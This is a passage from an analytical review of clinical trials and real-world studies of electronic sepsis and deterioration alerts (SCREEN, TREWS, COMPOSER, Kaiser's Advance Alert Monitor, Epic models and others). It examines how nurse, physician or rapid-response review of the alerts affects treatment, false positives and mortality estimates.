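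The harms deserve as much attention as the fall in deaths. After adjustment, about five fewer patients per 1,000 died in hospital, but about seven more per 1,000 started kidney replacement therapy. *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, also became more common, although resistant bacteria became less common. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the extra emergency calls may not reflect a real rise in cardiac arrests. The pandemic could have caused some of these harms, but the lower death rate comes from the same kind of adjustment, so distrusting the adjustment for the harms is also a reason to distrust it for the benefit.

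*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's article in Sensible Medicine, objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died within the 90 days counted as alive. The article also calculates a crude reduction in mortality of 0.1 percentage points, but the sign is wrong because crude mortality was slightly higher with the alert.

A trigger more sensitive than qSOFA, such as SIRS or NEWS2, might have done better in SCREEN by flagging more of the patients with sepsis, or worse by sending physicians more false alarms.

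### When staff have already acted

Smaller trials have mostly found no effect on deaths, and several found no effect on treatment either. A common reason is that the alert came too late to give staff new information.

Researchers individually randomised 1,123 patients on the medical and surgical wards of Stanford's hospital. The alert used a stricter rule, requiring a sign of infection, a sign of organ dysfunction and at least three SIRS criteria. It paged a roving nurse with intensive care training and, for medical patients, the treating physician; the surgical services had opted out. Staff were supposed to go to the bedside and decide whether the patient had severe sepsis. Within three hours, physicians ordered new antibiotics for 35.0% of patients with a live alert and 36.7% of those with a silent one. In-hospital mortality within 30 days was 6.2% and 6.8%, respectively.

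About six in ten of these alerts were correct, a far higher PPV than most sepsis algorithms achieve. But two thirds of the patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired. A rule that requires several signs of severe illness will raise fewer false alarms, but it will also tend to flag patients someone has already noticed. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The hospital had planned for 3,000 patients but ended randomisation early to switch the alert on for everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in antibiotic orders runs from about seven percentage points fewer to nearly four more.

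Even when the physicians agreed that a patient had sepsis, they often did not follow the recommended treatment. The researchers surveyed the physicians of 26 patients whose charts confirmed severe sepsis, and only two had given the full volume of fluid. Most of the others were worried about fluid overload, the same danger that Adam Hart saw in Henderson, so a better algorithm would not have changed their decisions.

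Children's Hospital Colorado tested a machine-learning model in a stepped-wedge trial in four emergency departments. The model used each child's record at arrival and again after two hours to predict septic shock in children who did not yet have it. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Implementation Trial of Predictive Modeling to Enhance Diagnosis and Improve Treatment*, its designers meant it to pick out the highest-risk children among those clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Putting the clinician's judgement first keeps the number of alerts low, but the model cannot catch cases that clinicians never suspect.

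*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports on 1,331 visits by children with suspected sepsis, out of 200,354 visits. The main outcome was whether the child received an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspicion. This happened in 39.0% of visits with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert did not speed up antibiotics or reduce the number of children who went into shock with low blood pressure.

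The two percentages are almost identical, but the estimate is imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.88). Starting from 38.9%, that interval corresponds to a range of about 28% to 54% with the alert. The alert group had 979 visits and the control group had 352, although a stepped-wedge schedule with one department switching at each step would give both groups equal department time. The departments' sizes or a busy winter may explain the imbalance. If the alert also led staff to suspect sepsis in milder cases, the two groups of children would not be fully comparable.

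In CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), the researchers point out that these departments had spent ten years improving sepsis care before the trial, and that an alert might help more in hospitals without good triage. The departments' clinicians asked to keep the tool anyway, as an unobtrusive safeguard against rare but catastrophic missed cases. The trial included only 1,331 visits, so it could easily have been too small to detect that benefit.

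Alerts have less potential still to help in intensive care, where nurses watch patients closely. Arabi and colleagues cite two intensive care trials, with 442 and 417 patients, in which electronic screening made no difference to the speed of treatment or to deaths.

### Trials in which treatment came sooner

Two trials in emergency departments found that patients received antibiotics sooner with machine-learning models. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) describe both trials in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

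At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues randomised individual patients and analysed 598 with sepsis. In the alert group, a flag appeared in the record without interrupting the physician, and the system sent a message to a pharmacist. Patients in this group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

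The pharmacist may have mattered more than the flag. A pharmacist who knows that a patient may have sepsis can prepare the drug or call the physician, which saves time even if the physician already suspects sepsis. Because the alert group got both the flag and the message, the trial cannot separate their effects. The gain of 1.6 days also seems large for a saving of 42 minutes. At the rates Rhee and colleagues found, 42 minutes would prevent at most about one death per 100 patients, even if every patient were in shock.

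Kijpaisalratana and colleagues randomised shifts in one emergency department in Thailand. On some shifts, alerts from a machine-learning model appeared on a display that all the staff could see. Among the 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour on these shifts, compared with 60.1% on the others. Within three hours, 94.5% and 89.0% had received them. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter on the shifts with alerts, at 46 minutes compared with 50.

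The result is less certain than the published p-value of 0.04 implies. Comparing the two percentages without accounting for shifts gives the same p-value, but patients on the same shift share staff and crowding, so a calculation that allowed for this would probably give weaker evidence. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* combines the waiting times for antibiotics in the Thai and Cleveland trials and estimates that alerts shortened them by 11%, but the confidence interval extends from a 49% reduction to a 56% increase.

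Reviews also disagree about what the Thai control group received. Taj and colleagues list a conventional rule-based alert, while *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes standard care. If Taj and colleagues are right, the trial measured the benefit of a better trigger with the rest of the process unchanged, so its eight-point gain does not show how much having an alert helps compared with having none.

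In an earlier trial, Shimabukuro and colleagues randomised 142 patients in two US intensive care units to a machine-learning model or the units' existing rule. The model's alerts went by telephone to the charge nurse, who began the usual sepsis evaluation. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, report that mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the model and the mean hospital stay was 10.3 days instead of 13.0. With about 70 patients in each group, that is a difference of roughly nine deaths. At Rhee and colleagues' highest estimate of the mortality reduction per hour of earlier treatment, preventing that many deaths would require treating patients more than eight hours sooner, so chance probably exaggerated the effect.

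Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomised trials from before June 2024, covering 3,409 patients with sepsis. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, close to SCREEN's adjusted 0.85, but its confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them about five minutes sooner on average, too little to explain a 16% reduction in the odds of death. The review concludes that the evidence is insufficient to recommend screening.

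### False positives after a clinician has agreed

Most trials include patients as soon as the algorithm flags them. A trial at Massachusetts General Hospital included patients only after a clinician had acknowledged a sepsis alert and indicated that sepsis was likely, which makes it unusually informative about the errors that remain after human review. The hospital's record system had been showing clinicians these pop-up alerts since 2017, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry.

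*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) tested reminders about care after sepsis is detected. The software generated a reminder when a patient was about to miss a deadline in the three-hour sepsis bundle, but it paged the responsible clinician only in alternate weeks. It generated reminders for 1,377 of the 3,269 patients in the trial.

| | Reminder paged (670 patients) | No page (707 patients) |
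|---|---|---|
| All bundle orders placed on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| All bundle care delivered on time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Antibiotics stopped within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| No pathogen in any culture | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |

About a third of these patients stopped antibiotics within two days, although both the software and a clinician had marked them as positive. If all of them were false positives and the rest had sepsis, the PPV after review would be about 66%, well below the 85% in the worked example.

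Early stopping is only a rough marker of error. Some patients may have stopped because they died or chose comfort care, and others without an infection may have stayed on antibiotics as a precaution. Negative cultures are even weaker evidence, because cultures often miss the cause of true sepsis. The 1,377 patients were those whose care was running late, and they may have included more doubtful cases than the rest. If all the other 1,892 patients had sepsis, the early stoppers would make up only 14% of all trial patients, and the PPV would be 86%. The true figure could easily lie between the two, so the worked example is probably optimistic.

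A clinician who accepts an alert may be judging only that sepsis is likely enough to treat for now. This is often the right decision when delay is dangerous. Stopping antibiotics two days later works as a late stage of review, correcting a false positive without making patients with sepsis wait for treatment. But two days of antibiotics can still cause harm, and clinicians cannot undo a large infusion of fluid.

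The reminders got more patients through the sepsis bundle on time, but they could not identify which patients needed it. Deaths were almost equal between groups, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

### Nurse, prescriber or both

SEPTIC, at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, comes closest to testing who should receive an alert. The registry lists both of its parts as completed. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* included 25,668 patients, and its *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients (SEPTIC-IP)* included 12,284. As of December 2026, no results appear to be public.

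The system randomly assigns each patient who meets the SIRS criteria to one of four groups: no alert, an alert to nurses, an alert to prescribers, or an alert to both. The alert appears when the nurse or prescriber opens the patient's chart. According to Columbia University, the emergency part started in November 2023 and reached its primary completion date in April 2024. The hospitals enrolled about 160 patients a day over that period, which gives some idea of how many alerts such a broad rule produces, even with patients already being treated for sepsis excluded.

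This is a factorial design, in which each patient helps to answer two questions at once. If N, P, B and O are the shares of patients who receive timely treatment with a nurse alert, a prescriber alert, both alerts and no alert, then:

Effect of alerting nurses = ½ × [(N − O) + (B − P)]

Interaction = (B − P) − (N − O)

Suppose that 10% of patients receive timely treatment with no alert, 14% with a nurse alert, 13% with a prescriber alert and 15% with both. Alerting nurses then adds three percentage points on average. The interaction is minus two points, because a nurse alert adds four points on its own but only two when the prescriber also gets one. A hospital with these results might decide that the second alert is not worth the interruption.

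Comparing the nurse-only group (N) with the prescriber-only group (P) comes closest to testing staged review. In the nurse-only group, the prescriber hears about the alert only if the nurse passes it on, while the prescriber-only group has no separate nursing stage. With about 6,400 emergency patients in each group and treatment rates near 10%, the trial could measure the difference to within about one percentage point.

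The main outcome will not show which route makes fewer errors, though. In Columbia University's trial registration, a patient counts as a success if staff draw lactate and two blood cultures and start a new intravenous antimicrobial drug within three hours of the first alert. The same standard applies to everyone who meets the SIRS criteria, including the many who do not have sepsis. The success rate therefore falls when a nurse correctly dismisses a false alarm, and a physician can raise it by treating every flagged patient.

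The secondary outcomes should help, as they include deaths, antibiotic harms and treatment times among patients who meet Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event definition. But alerts that prompt more cultures and antibiotics make more patients meet those definitions, so deaths and harms among all patients would be more reliable measures. The same clinicians treat patients in all four groups, so what they learn from visible alerts may narrow the differences between groups.

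### Why trials rarely compare two ways of reviewing

For most hospitals, the immediate question is whether to switch an alert on. This is easy to test because the same algorithm can run for everyone while only some staff see its output. Testing a change in who reviews the alerts is harder because it requires different rosters, training and sometimes job descriptions, and a hospital can hardly reassign its nurses for each patient. *RCT of Sepsis Machine Learning Algorithm* specifies a staged response, in which a nurse examines the patient first and a physician does so only if the nurse suspects sepsis. This response is part of the trial's procedure for handling alerts, and the trial does not set out to vary it.

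A trial comparing two kinds of review would also need far more patients. SCREEN's planners calculated they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%. If the difference in mortality between two ways of reviewing the same alerts were half as large, a trial would need roughly four times as many patients, or about 260,000. A trial that measured time to treatment instead could be smaller, but it would count faster treatment as an improvement even when the alert was a false positive.

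Researchers have occasionally varied part of the process. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a small study that sent alerts to clinicians by randomly chosen delivery methods in a 54-bed intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. Such a study can show which delivery method clinicians respond to soonest, but not whether a nurse should screen the alerts first.

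To measure the errors that review adds and removes, a trial could use the same trigger on every ward and randomise wards to nurse-first or physician-first review. Independent assessors, unaware of the reviewers' decisions, would then have to check a sample of the dismissed and unflagged patients for sepsis. The trial would also need a record of those decisions, such as the physicians' "yes" and "no" answers in SCREEN. Without the independent checks, the trials can only estimate the effect of the whole intervention, which, as Kosmidis and colleagues explain, includes who receives the output and what they do with it.

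In this table, results for the alert or reminder group come first.

| Trial | Trigger | Who received the alert | Unit randomised | Patients | Treatment | Deaths or other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Rule (qSOFA) | Bedside nurse, charge nurse and physician | Ward | 60,055 | Among patients with alerts, new antibiotics 80.8% v 72.2% | Deaths 3.2% v 3.1%; adjusted relative risk 0.85 |
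| Stanford | Rule (infection, organ dysfunction and SIRS) | Roving nurse; physician for medical patients | Patient | 1,123 | New antibiotic orders within 3 hours 35.0% v 36.7% | Deaths 6.2% v 6.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Learned model | Physician and pharmacist | Patient | 598 with sepsis | Antibiotics at 2.3 v 3.0 hours | 24.1 v 22.5 days alive and out of hospital |
| Thailand | Learned model | Emergency staff, on a shared display | Shift | 574 with sepsis | Antibiotics within 1 hour 68.4% v 60.1% | – |
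| Two US intensive care units | Learned model v existing rule | Charge nurse | Patient | 142 | – | Deaths 12.4 percentage points lower |
| Colorado, children | Learned model | Emergency clinicians | Department | 1,331 visits with suspected sepsis | Antibiotic and fluid within 1 hour 39.0% v 38.9% | No difference in shock |
| Massachusetts General | Rule, then a clinician's agreement | Responsible clinician, by reminder page | Alternating weeks | 1,377 | Full bundle on time 22.7% v 17.1% | Deaths 8.4% v 8.3% |
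| SEPTIC, New York | Rule (SIRS) | Nobody, nurse, prescriber or both | Patient | 25,668 emergency; 12,284 inpatient | No public results | No public results |

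## Outcomes where staged systems are in routine use

Most hospitals that adopt a sepsis alert don't run a trial; they train staff, switch the alert on and, at best, compare deaths before and after. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, but only three measured patient outcomes: the Thai trial and two studies that followed COMPOSER in San Diego and TREWS in and around Maryland. Evidence on other routes of review comes from alerts for patients who are getting worse for any reason, including sepsis.

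### COMPOSER and the bedside nurse

At UC San Diego's two emergency departments, COMPOSER uses each patient's record to estimate every hour the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. If the data look unlike anything in its training set, perhaps because of a typing error, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. After a high score, an alert appears the next time the nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the main reasons for it. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that sepsis care is already in progress, or that the physician will be notified immediately. The first answer silences the alert for eight hours, and either of the others silences it for 12. No alert appears if the patient's sepsis bundle has already begun.

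The software raised about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, which was a light workload. Nurses chose to notify the physician in about 55% of cases and closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert went live, in December 2022, with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 percentage points. The published result is larger, a fall of 1.9 points or 17%, because it compares the 9.5% with a prediction of what would have happened without the alert. A statistical model learned from the earlier months and then projected them forward:

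Monthly death rate = underlying trend + effects of season, patient mix and patient numbers + random variation

The difference between the observed rate and the projected rate is the estimated effect of the alert. These are some of the results:

| | Projected without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Full sepsis bundle | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 84.6% |
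| Full fluid volume on time, in shock or low blood pressure | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Some adjustment was necessary because the alert was in use from December to April, and patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But more than half of the 1.9-point difference comes from the projected rise in deaths, and the observed rate is only just below the projection's 95% range of 9.8% to 13.0%. The model's only winter data came from early 2021 and 2021–22, when COVID-19 was straining hospitals. The model adjusted for patients' COVID-19 status, but that may not account for everything that was different about those winters.

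The size of the effect is also hard to explain through the alert itself. The estimate amounts to 22 deaths prevented. The share of patients given antibiotics on time rose by 1.8 points, which is at most about 21 additional patients, so timely treatment would have had to save almost every one of them. The effect is also large relative to the number of alerts, which was about 1,120 in the period, at 235 a month. The team had set the threshold to catch 80% of cases, and earlier work had found a PPV of 20.1% at that setting, which gives about 225 correct alerts. At the projected death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, and the alert would have had to prevent 22 of those deaths.

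The positive predictive value in live use may have been higher, and the patients the software flagged may have been sicker than average. Staff may also have become more alert to sepsis in all patients, as the researchers suggest. That would be a benefit, but it might fade, and a poster campaign might achieve some of it too.

### When the alert changes who counts as a case

The death rate among patients with sepsis can fall because fewer of them die or because hospitals count more mild cases. If a hospital has 300 patients with sepsis and 30 die, the death rate is 10%. An alert might then lead physicians to take cultures from 30 more patients with mild infections and give them antibiotics, which adds them to the sepsis count. If all 30 survive, as they would have without the alert, the death rate drops to 9.1% even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

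The San Diego study may have had this problem, because it counted only patients for whom clinicians had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. The two departments recorded 7.2 cases a day before the alert and 7.9 afterwards, or about 110 more patients than the earlier rate would have produced. If none of those 110 was at risk of dying, the death rate among the other patients after the alert was 10.5%, and the reduction was about half of the reported 1.9 points.

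The median organ failure score and median lactate level were the same in both periods. This is evidence against this explanation, because an influx of mild cases might have lowered them. Winter infections could also account for the extra patients. Counting all deaths among emergency patients would avoid the problem, though the effect of a sepsis alert would be harder to detect in such a large group.

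Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, an urban "safety net" hospital. At the other, a specialist academic centre with the same alert, the death rate did not change significantly. Perhaps the first had more room to improve. The team reports no other improvement projects at the time, but both departments began using the alert on the same day, so the study had no comparison group without it.

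It also left out the patients whom COMPOSER flagged and who turned out not to have sepsis. Whether they received antibiotics they did not need is therefore unknown, and so is the cost of the false alarms that nurses passed on. (The hospital later added a language model to reduce false alarms.)

### Nurses who review from a distance

The Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke, who read charts and telephone the emergency physician, review two groups of patients. Every hour, the model updates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a separate check runs every five minutes to identify patients who already meet the sepsis criteria.

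Sandhu and colleagues report that the emergency department receives about 80,000 visits a year, or 220 a day. During the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven more were at high risk. At ten minutes a chart, reading all 21 charts would take three and a half hours a day, which one nurse on each shift could manage alongside other duties. Starting there made sense because nearly 68% of the hospital's sepsis occurs within 24 hours of arrival.

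The effect on patients is much less clear. The review says Sepsis Watch improved compliance with the bundle, citing *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). But the review's figures, 62.2% for antibiotics within three hours and 89.8% for blood cultures, describe care before the system went live. The San Diego team knew of no results from Duke on deaths or other patient outcomes when it published in January 2024.

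Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor has a similar nursing stage and much better outcome data. The software monitors patients outside intensive care for general deterioration. Nurses at a remote centre review each alert and contact the hospital's rapid response team about the patients who seem to need it.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in turn between August 2016 and February 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) covers 548,838 hospital stays. The patient's score reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of them (8%). The system was live for 15,487 of these stays, and the other 28,462 served as the comparison group. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, deaths within 30 days of the alert were 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

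This is stronger evidence than San Diego's. Patients entered the study because of a score, not because a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not lower the death rate. Hospitals also adopted the system one after another, so a bad winter would have affected both those using it and those still waiting for it.

As in SCREEN, however, the live data come from later months on average, so any general improvement in care would make the system look more effective. Unlike the SCREEN team, Kaiser did not randomise the order in which its hospitals went live, and those that were ready first may have been better run.

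The 16% figure already includes the effect of the remote nurses' mistakes, because the study compared everyone who reached the threshold, and a patient whom a nurse wrongly dismissed still counted in the group with the system. No hospital sent the same alerts straight to its response team, so the study cannot show whether the nurses' filter helped. It also cannot show how much of the benefit went to patients with sepsis, since the same alert would also pick up heart failure or internal bleeding.

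### What providers did with 31,591 TREWS alerts

TREWS, used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, leaves the decision about whether a patient has sepsis to physicians and other providers at the bedside. An alert appears as an icon in the provider's patient list, without a pop-up or a page. Clicking the icon shows the reasons for the alert, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and the treatment given so far. The provider examines the patient and records whether the patient has sepsis at that moment, but responding to the alert is optional. A nurse can also review the alert first and bring in the provider if there are signs of a new infection or confusion.

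Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, examined 469,419 encounters from April 2018 to March 2020. They retrospectively identified 9,805 patients with sepsis, 82% of whom TREWS had flagged. Providers recorded an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

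These figures allow a far larger-scale measurement of what review added and lost than the four studies of alerts and reviewers discussed earlier. The middle row is calculated from published percentages.

| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by TREWS | 8,033 | 23,558 | 25% |
| Evaluated by a provider | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 27% |
| Confirmed by the provider | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% |

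Providers dismissed about three quarters of the false alarms and 29% of the true cases they evaluated. In the worked example, the nurse alone removes 80% of the false alarms and loses 10% of the true cases. TREWS and the providers together identified 55% of all patients with sepsis. Of the rest, TREWS never flagged about 1,770. More were lost in review, where providers dismissed about 2,200 after evaluation and did not evaluate about 430.

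Some of the dismissals were probably correct at the time, because the patient had not yet developed sepsis. Confirmations, in contrast, are biased toward being counted as correct, as they were in Amland and colleagues' study, because a provider who confirms an alert is likely to place the orders that the case definition requires.

Most patients whose alerts were dismissed were eventually treated. A narrower group consisted of 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and were evaluated within three hours. All of them got their first antibiotics within a day of the alert, and most stayed on them for at least four days. Providers had dismissed 712 of these alerts, again 29%, and in this group a wrong dismissal delayed treatment.

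Providers were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was younger, lacked the usual symptoms or was severely ill in ways that something other than sepsis could explain. They also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. Emergency staff dismissed fewer, as did providers who had recently dealt with an alert.

Prompt evaluation was less likely when the unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This is some of the better evidence of overload in live use because all the patients had sepsis, so staff were not just correctly ignoring false alerts. It does not distinguish alert fatigue from a shortage of time.

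### Does prompt confirmation save lives?

According to Taj and colleagues, the main outcome study of TREWS followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals. It analysed the 6,877 whose sepsis the software flagged before they received antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a provider confirmed within three hours than among the others.

This analysis compared two responses to a live alert. Every patient had an alert, so the analysis cannot show how patients would have fared without TREWS. Providers also did not choose at random which alerts to confirm.

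Suppose that sepsis is obvious in some patients, 12% of whom die, and obscured by other serious illness in the rest, 20% of whom die. If obvious cases make up 75% of the promptly confirmed patients but only 35% of the others, the death rates are 14% and 17.2%. The promptly confirmed group's death rate is then 3.2 percentage points lower even if prompt confirmation makes no difference.

The researchers adjusted for severity and other recorded differences, which should remove part of this effect. But a provider's doubts about a patient rest partly on things nobody records. The pattern of dismissals that Henry, Adams and colleagues found also fits the illustration, except that patients over 70 were more likely to get a prompt evaluation. Since older patients die more often, this should have made prompt confirmation look less useful than it is.

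Staffing is another possible explanation. When a ward has enough nurses and physicians, they can answer an alert within the hour. They can also notice a falling blood pressure sooner and finish an infusion on time, whether or not the patient has an alert. Providers evaluated more alerts promptly on the day shift, when hospitals usually have the most staff.

Earlier antibiotics can explain only part of the published difference of 3.3 deaths per 100 patients. Timely confirmation was associated with an antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner. At the rates Rhee and colleagues found, that would prevent at most 2.8 deaths per 100 patients in shock and 0.7 per 100 patients without shock who had high warning scores. It would not account for the full difference even if every patient had been in shock. Confirmation may bring other benefits, such as fluids and closer monitoring, but the difference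 is probably too large to be the effect of confirmation alone.

Henry, Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that sells the software. This is a reason to want another team to replicate the results, though it does not invalidate them.

### Epic's model, before and after staff could see it

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, evaluates Epic's sepsis model in one health system, which first ran it in silent mode and made it visible to clinicians on 21 August 2024. The study compares 86,884 encounters before that date with 14,254 from the four months after it. The researchers trained models on the earlier encounters to predict what would have happened in the later ones without the alert. Mortality in the later encounters was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%. Prolonged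 stays were also less common than expected (5.6% versus 8.0%), as was antibiotic use (43.5% versus 47.0%).

A fall in both deaths and antibiotic use would be the best result for a hospital, because it would mean that review was removing false positives without adding misses. This is possible in principle, since a low score might reassure a physician who would otherwise have treated a doubtful case. The preprint reports no increase in harm from delayed treatment.

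The number of encounters raises a serious doubt, however. The hospitals recorded about 195 encounters a day before the change and about 111 a day after it. A sepsis alert does not cut admissions by 43%, so something else must have changed, such as which wards or patients were included. For example, if the later records omitted patients still in hospital when the researchers collected the data, long stays and deaths would both look rarer. Sepsis was also less common in the later period, as it would be in a healthier group of patients. The prediction models can correct for differences in the patients' records, but here they would have to correct for large ones.

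Kaiser's staggered rollout is one way to guard against such changes. Another is to follow wards without the alert over the same months and subtract their change:

Effect = (after − before, with the alert) − (after − before, without it)

Kosmidis and colleagues list a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert whose risk information charge nurses and bedside nurses used to plan monitoring and assign patients. The study compared changes on wards with and without the alert, using 13,649 general medicine admissions from before and after its introduction and 8,470 admissions to specialist medical wards that did not have it. If, hypothetically, deaths fell from 3.0% to 2.4% on wards with an alert and from 3.0% to 2.8% on wards without one, the estimated effect of the alert would be a fall of 0.4 percentage points, not 0.6. The method assumes that both kinds of ward would have changed by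 the same amount without the alert. Patients on specialist wards may differ enough to make that assumption false, but a hospital-wide change such as a new admissions policy would at least affect both groups.

### A cut-off as a natural experiment

At Stanford's hospital, an alert goes to nurses and physicians at the same time and brings them together to discuss the patient. The alert uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfer, cardiac arrest, death or a call to the rapid response team. According to The Hospitalist, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes from 31 measurements, and a score of 65 triggers the alert.

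*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) followed 9,938 patients on four general medicine units in 2021 and 2022. Its main outcome was escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Among patients at the alert threshold, the alert was associated with an escalation rate 10.4 percentage points lower.

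The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which takes advantage of the fact that the software treats a score of 64 differently from a score of 65 although the two patients are almost equally ill. Risk rises gradually with the score, while the chance of an alert jumps at 65. The researchers estimate how escalation varies with the score on each side and measure the gap where the two lines meet the threshold:

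Effect = escalation rate just above 65 − escalation rate just below 65

Suppose that escalation rises steadily with the score and reaches 35% just below the threshold of 65. Without an alert, it should also be about 35% just above the threshold. If it is 25% instead, the alert has probably prevented 10 escalations per 100 patients. Comparing all patients above the threshold with all those below would give the wrong answer, because patients above it are sicker and would have more escalations even if the alert worked well.

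Patients on both sides of the threshold were on the same wards in the same months, with the same staff, so a pandemic wave or a new chief nurse would affect a patient scoring 64 as much as one scoring 65. A before-and-after study, by contrast, has to assume that nothing else important changed when the alert went live. The researchers also do not need to know every way in which patients differ, as long as those differences do not also change abruptly at 65.

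If staff could see the score and had other habits tied to 65, the gap would include the effect of those habits. The score also changes 96 times a day, which makes it less clear which value should represent a patient. The result applies only to patients close to the threshold, so it is weak evidence about someone who scores 90. Because most of the information comes from those patients, the estimate is also less precise than one would expect from a total of 9,938.

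The choice of outcome is a more serious limitation. Two of the three events are decisions by staff. When an alert has already brought a physician to the bedside, the nurse has less reason to call the rapid response team, so escalation would fall even if the patient's condition were no better. The measure does not include deaths. An overview of research on older warning scores, *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, likewise found that before-and-after studies pointed to changes in how staff escalate care, while the evidence on deaths was mixed and came mostly from non-randomised studies.

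### Straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the same index as Stanford but sends the alerts to a different group. A committee began testing the index at the system's main hospital in February 2023. It first reduced the number of alerts and then decided to send them to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the attending physician, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

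EDI scores below 30 are green, those from 30 to 59 are yellow, and higher ones are red. A red score sends a notification to the phones of the team on duty. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the team gets no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care, is receiving comfort care only, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules do some of the screening that a nurse would do in a staged design, but they can use only what is in the record.

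Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and reported the results in NEJM AI in 2026. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response evaluation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* summarises the study.

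The headline 18% reduction is in the risk-adjusted odds of death. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so part of that fall came from differences between the patients in the two periods. If the death rate starts at 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds lowers it to about 19.8%. This is 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, or a fall of about 14% in the risk of death.

The effect is still very large for the extra work involved. About 12 more patients per 100 had an evaluation, so if those evaluations explained the whole difference, the team would have prevented one death for every four additional patients it saw. Experienced critical care staff can save some patients whom a ward has overlooked, but they are very unlikely to save one in four. Part of the difference may have come from earlier evaluation of patients the team would have seen anyway. The rest could come from other changes the hospitals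 made or from unrelated trends, since this was another before-and-after comparison.

The researchers credit the whole program, including staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Pennic goes further, saying the steady rate of intensive care transfers proves that early evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers. The steady rate is equally consistent with the team examining more patients and finding that most of the additional ones did not need intensive care.

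Although alerts went directly to the rapid response team, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no recorded rapid response evaluation while the system was running. The suppression rules must account for some of these. In others, the team may have looked at the chart and decided not to visit. This is effectively a review stage, and the team can miss a true case there.

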